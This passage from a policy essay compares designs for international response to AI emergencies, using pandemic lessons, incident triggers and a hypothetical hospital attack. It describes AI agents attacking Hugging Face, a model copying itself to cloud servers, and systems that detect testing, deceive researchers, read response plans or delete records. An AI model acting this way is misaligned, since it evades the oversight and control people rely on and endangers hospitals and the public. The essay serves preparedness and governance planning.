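Public budgets are small compared with what one company spends on investigating itself. The main US federal centre for testing AI has about $15 million a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute nearly $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. OpenAI said its search for past incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the American centre's entire budget would last:

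$15 million ÷ $500,000 a day = 30 days

### Investigators, institutes and scientific panels

Outside investigators need an AI company's permission to examine an incident. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its findings on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. GovAI says such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It also notes that EU law does not require independent investigations. METR cannot demand a company's records, and it has no official standing to tell governments what to do with its findings.

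Government institutes have better access, since the US and British ones have arrangements to test some models before release. In 2024, several governments linked their institutes in an international network to develop common testing methods. The network has no duty to receive or relay incident reports. Australia belongs to the network, yet its institute heard of the Medicare breach four days after the country's signals intelligence agency did.

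The EU comes closer to having an alarm, because a scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a serious risk. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, a regular assessment by experts from many countries of what AI systems can do and how well safeguards work. But the panel's alerts go only to the EU's own regulator, and the international report is a summary of research, not a way to respond to incidents.

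In 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and a yearly dialogue on AI governance among governments, companies and others. Both may help states agree on what counts as dangerous, but neither can declare an emergency, inspect a company or coordinate a response.

None of these bodies is responsible for checking whether governments can receive a warning and act on it. An exercise in which a company sent Services Australia a fictional alert might have exposed the unread inbox and taken only a few days of staff time.

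## Which pandemic lessons apply to AI emergencies

The debate over a central international body for AI began before the COVID-19 pandemic, and little of it rests on evidence from health. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew mostly on trade and environmental treaties. They argued that a central body would carry more political weight and spare governments from following many separate forums. But they warned that it could take years to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Strict rules might also keep out the states that lead in AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than having many separate ones.

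Their paper discusses health mainly as a warning about corporate influence at WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Their evidence on speed is about negotiating rules. Negotiations can be slow even if the resulting body acts quickly, as WHO did in starting its COVID-19 response.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that AI might need internationally and groups them into four institutions. One would build scientific consensus, one would set standards and perhaps check compliance, one would give underserved countries access to advanced AI, and one would do safety research. The paper uses Gavi and the Global Fund as models only for the access body. Emergency response is not among the eight functions, and the paper does not claim that its grouping is the best one.

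*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers only the US government's readiness for AI emergencies. It looks for gaps in how officials would detect a threat, alert the right people and respond. One of its proposals is an AI office modelled partly on the White House's pandemic office, which was created after COVID-19 and had not yet faced a pandemic.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct use of the International Health Regulations, citing them as an example of mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, which gives everyone the same information in time to act. The regulations are written that way, but reporting in Wuhan did not work that way.

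Mengesha also expects AI to be harder because its harms do not fit into neat categories, there may be too little time to learn by trial and error, and governments have to prepare before the kind of disaster that usually prompts them to. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) similarly argues that lasting international rules have mostly followed disasters, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl. Even a disaster may not be enough, since COVID-19 led to a treaty that states still cannot sign.

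### Signals and alarms

An early signal helps only if an organisation is required to find out what it means. Before the 2026 Ebola epidemic, four clusters of illness went unexplained, and no organisation clearly had that duty. For such a duty to work, people outside the responsible organisation must be able to see the signal, and investigators must be able to get the evidence.

Neither condition reliably holds for AI. Doctors and journalists can notice sick people whatever their government wants, but the best evidence of what an AI agent did is usually in its developer's records. The nearest equivalent of a doctor who posts a warning is a company employee. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers, and a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. Alongside a duty to investigate, companies would need a duty to search their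 own records, because in the Medicare case no one else had a signal to follow up.

Whoever receives a report must also be able to act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) rates 13 government capabilities against 28 imagined crises. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no realistic substitute, so a government that lacked any one of them might fail. The ratings are tentative because the researchers assigned them themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability. They also identified 52 other capabilities that they did not rate.

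An alarm also changes little unless it obliges somebody to act who would otherwise wait, as most governments did in February 2020. Attaching duties to an AI alarm is easier in one respect, because the first to act would have to be a few developers and cloud companies. The countries where those companies operate can pass laws requiring them, for example, to preserve records, look for unauthorised copies of a model and answer questions within hours. That does not require a treaty among 190 states, though governments elsewhere could still ignore the alarm.

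Agreement that something is wrong does not by itself produce a joint response. The chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Just Security, a law and policy site, called this an easy case because child sexual abuse material is not protected speech anywhere, but said the global response had still failed.

The alarm also needs a trigger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrowed the idea of the four diseases that states must always report. They would alert other countries, before anyone had confirmed harm, in three situations:

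- A model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Someone copies a model's weights out of the developer's systems.
- The developer loses control of the model.

The researchers tested these and their other criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted an international response, two a lower alert and three neither. One of those three involved military AI targeting, which the framework excludes because it follows existing legal exemptions. Because the researchers chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, the exercise is better at exposing gaps than at showing that the criteria work. The military gap is serious because governments are least likely to volunteer information about military AI.

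Some harms from AI, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, have no clear beginning or end, so an alert issued whenever they were present would never be lifted. Gomez and colleagues suggest issuing one only when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally, much as banks react to an unusual rise in fraud. This is sensible, but companies would need to count the same things in the same way, which they do not yet do.

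### Money and coordination

Emergency funding must be in place before an emergency begins. COVAX and the pandemic bonds both showed the harm of waiting for money, and The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) still listed the shortage of surge funding as a priority. The lesson applies to AI emergencies in which responders need to buy something immediately and cannot pay for it themselves.

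That is only partly true for AI. Switching off a system costs little, and the companies that run the most capable ones are rich. The money would matter more to hospitals that have to rebuild their computers, poorer governments and independent investigators. Keeping 50 specialists on call at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, as much as the budget of the main US federal centre for testing AI. A fund should also pay on evidence of damage without waiting to learn the cause, which can take days to identify, as when OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

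The case for agreeing on a coordination platform beforehand is stronger for AI emergencies than for pandemics. The health agencies formed the ACT-Accelerator about three months after WHO declared an emergency, when most of the pandemic was still to come. An AI emergency could be over within that time. Chatham House also warns that improvising the whole response would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and recommends drafting commitments that states can adopt when one begins.

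Such an agreement requires participants who are known in advance and keep their promises under pressure. In an AI emergency, the participants are easier to identify than in a pandemic. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for set scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Without a penalty like this, a company could file an impressive plan and ignore it, as governments ignored their promises of cooperation in 2020.

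Information sharing needs the same preparation. During COVID-19, officials often found useful data scattered or inaccessible. *Non-traditional data in pandemic preparedness and response* (2025) recommends that public bodies and private data holders agree in advance on terms for sharing data in emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds Chinese, European and American policies converging on graded responses and rapid reporting. This gives the governments some common ground to build on, but it does not oblige them to share information with each other.

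Planners can also prepare for the wrong emergency. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the resulting plans did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. For AI emergencies, it is therefore safer to agree on who decides, who pays and whom to call than to write a detailed plan for one kind of failure.

### Monitors and scarce remedies

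A monitor's warnings have little effect unless somebody is required to respond, and nobody was required to respond to the GPMB's. Requiring a response would not be enough for AI, because the monitor must first get the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

But AI regulators could have leverage that no health monitor has had. A regulator might bar a company from selling a new model until the company had answered a monitor's findings in writing. However, a model can do harm before it goes on sale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so the duty to answer would have to cover testing and internal use as well.

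The record of vaccine sharing suggests that whoever controls scarce supplies decides who gets them first. This lesson applies least directly to AI emergencies, because the remedy is often not scarce. Unlike a vaccine dose, which protects one person, a software fix can be copied at almost no cost to protect every computer that runs the same program.

But somebody has to install the repair, and many hospitals have few people who can. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, which puts anyone who hasn't yet installed it in more danger than before it was published. Access to the most capable defensive models is scarce too. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could use advanced AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but they warn that such a system would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Its owner would therefore have a reason to restrict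 it even if copies were free.

The ability to stop a system may be even scarcer. Mengesha and colleagues point out that cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are. A country with neither the developer nor the data centre would depend on another government's decision, much as African countries depended on India's in April 2021.

### What makes AI harder, and what makes it easier

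The main difference is speed. With the early estimate of a 6.4-day doubling time in Wuhan, a one-day delay meant about 11% more infections. If the number of computers under attack doubled every six hours, an invented rate, the same delay would multiply the damage by 16:

2^(1/6.4) ≈ 1.11

2^(24/6) = 16

Attacks cannot grow like this for long, because they run out of vulnerable computers. Even so, a 24-hour reporting deadline that is reasonable for a biological virus could be far too long for an AI system.

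An AI system may also react to the people investigating it in ways that a virus cannot, such as by reading their response plan or deleting records. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a model recognises when researchers are testing it, and they cannot tell whether it is deceiving them. Responders would need to communicate and keep evidence on computers that the system cannot reach, and to treat its apparent good behaviour as weak evidence that the danger had passed.

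Governments sometimes hide outbreaks to protect trade. They would have a stronger motive to hide incidents involving military AI, because admitting one could reveal what their systems can do. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, proposes that officials cite a specific risk to justify secrecy and submit their decision to later review. This might restrain a government that accepts the rule, but it would not help a foreign country that does not know an incident has happened.

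Other differences make AI emergencies easier to respond to. Few companies can build the most capable systems, which need large data centres. Good records may show exactly what an agent did and which organisations it reached, whereas a contact tracer depends on a patient's memory. Responders may also be able to shut down the source completely, which is impossible with a virus that has spread among people.

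All of these advantages shrink once outsiders have copies of the model's weights. Wasil and colleagues therefore focus mostly on preventing that scenario. Pandemic planners, by contrast, assume that some outbreaks will escape and that responders can still limit the harm. AI planners probably need both approaches, since some copies may be too weak or have too little computing power to cause a catastrophe.

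### A hypothetical incident

Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers, then asking who would notice and who could legally stop it. Suppose the developer is in country A, the rented servers are in country B, and the model is using them to break into hospitals around the world. It has entered ten hospitals at hour 0, and the total doubles every six hours until all its servers are shut off. A hospital in country C notices at hour 6. The numbers are illustrative.

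In the divided system, national cyber agencies, AI institutes and companies have separate jobs and no agreed leader. The single agency handles AI emergencies worldwide, but like WHO it needs a government's consent to act in that country. In the last version, the bodies stay separate but have agreed beforehand who leads and what each must do when the leader asks. The table shows the hour when each step is complete.

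| Step | Divided system | Single agency | Division with a pre-agreed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital reports the attack | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Investigators trace the first servers | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| The cloud company receives a valid request to switch them off | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| The developer recognises its model and finds a second set of servers | 30 | 18 | 16 |
| All servers are off | 36 | 24 | 18 |
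| Hospitals entered by then | 640 | 160 | 80 |

The divided system loses most of its time between organisations. Country C's cyber agency emails its counterpart in country B, where nobody reads the message for eight hours. Once the cloud company has the request, country B's cyber agency and AI institute spend six hours deciding whose case it is. They contact the developer only after that, and it needs another six hours to search its records. Switching off the second set of servers takes a new request and six more hours.

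The single agency starts two hours late because country C's cyber agency has to pass the case on. It knows whom to call, so it contacts the developer at hour 12, as soon as it has traced the servers. It then waits eight hours for country B's consent, and the shutdown takes four more.

With a pre-agreed lead, country C's cyber agency alerts everyone at hour 10. Country B's own agency already has the legal power to order a shutdown and has promised to use it, so the valid request takes two hours. The developer still needs six hours to search its records. An agreement about leadership would not remove that delay, though better records might.

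These results depend on the assumptions. If country B took 20 hours to consent instead of eight, the single agency would finish at hour 36, no sooner than the divided system. If country A kept the developer's findings secret for a day because the model had a military use, even the version with a lead would not finish until hour 42, and by then the model would have entered 1,280 hospitals.

Country C may also blame country B, because the attack appears to come from there. The forum post on the first 72 hours recommends opening a technical channel between the two governments before anyone makes a public accusation. In this example, that channel should open at hour 10, long before the developer has explained what happened.

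### The best case for each design

A single agency would be most valuable to countries that have no large AI companies. Their officials could call one number without having to know which foreign ministry or company was responsible. The agency could also hire scarce experts for whom several bodies would otherwise compete. If its mandate were clear, it would also prevent hours of argument over who should handle a case.

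That advantage would depend on how the agency worked internally. Although WHO was a single organisation, warnings stalled between its offices during the West African Ebola epidemic. The United States and China would also have to accept an AI agency, and they would be unlikely to give it authority over their most sensitive systems. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An AI agency that took as long would come too late for the systems that already worry governments.

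The divided system can start with people already at work. National cyber agencies know their hospitals and power companies, and health agencies know how to handle a biological attack. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively rate existing institutions as able to improvise more of the response to cyberattacks and biological threats than to a loss of control. Dividing the work also means that a second body might catch the first one's mistake. A single agency that mistook the hospital attack for ordinary crime and lost a day would finish at hour 48, after 2,560 break-ins. Separate bodies can also raise the alarm independently, as Africa CDC did over mpox in 2024, a day before WHO.

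The best argument for dividing the work under one pre-agreed lead is that a second opinion helps establish what is happening but is much less useful in deciding who should act. Other bodies could investigate independently and disagree in public, while the lead decided which task came next and who did it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis, which they consider feasible without much new money. A small group of states could apply this internationally. Cihon and colleagues suggest beginning some agreements with a critical mass of important states, which for AI emergencies would be the countries that host the main developers and data centres.

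Other countries would have reason to distrust such a group, as many distrusted the early design of COVAX. They should at least have the right to receive warnings and ask the lead for help. The agreement would also need a deputy from another country to take over if the lead's government or a company from the lead's country had caused the incident.

Naming a different lead for each class of crisis can also cause delay when a crisis belongs to two classes. If an AI system broke into a laboratory and stole the design of a pathogen, it would cause both a cyber emergency and a biological one, and the two leads could lose the first hours deciding which of them is in charge. They would avoid this delay if whoever received the first report led until the other explicitly took over.
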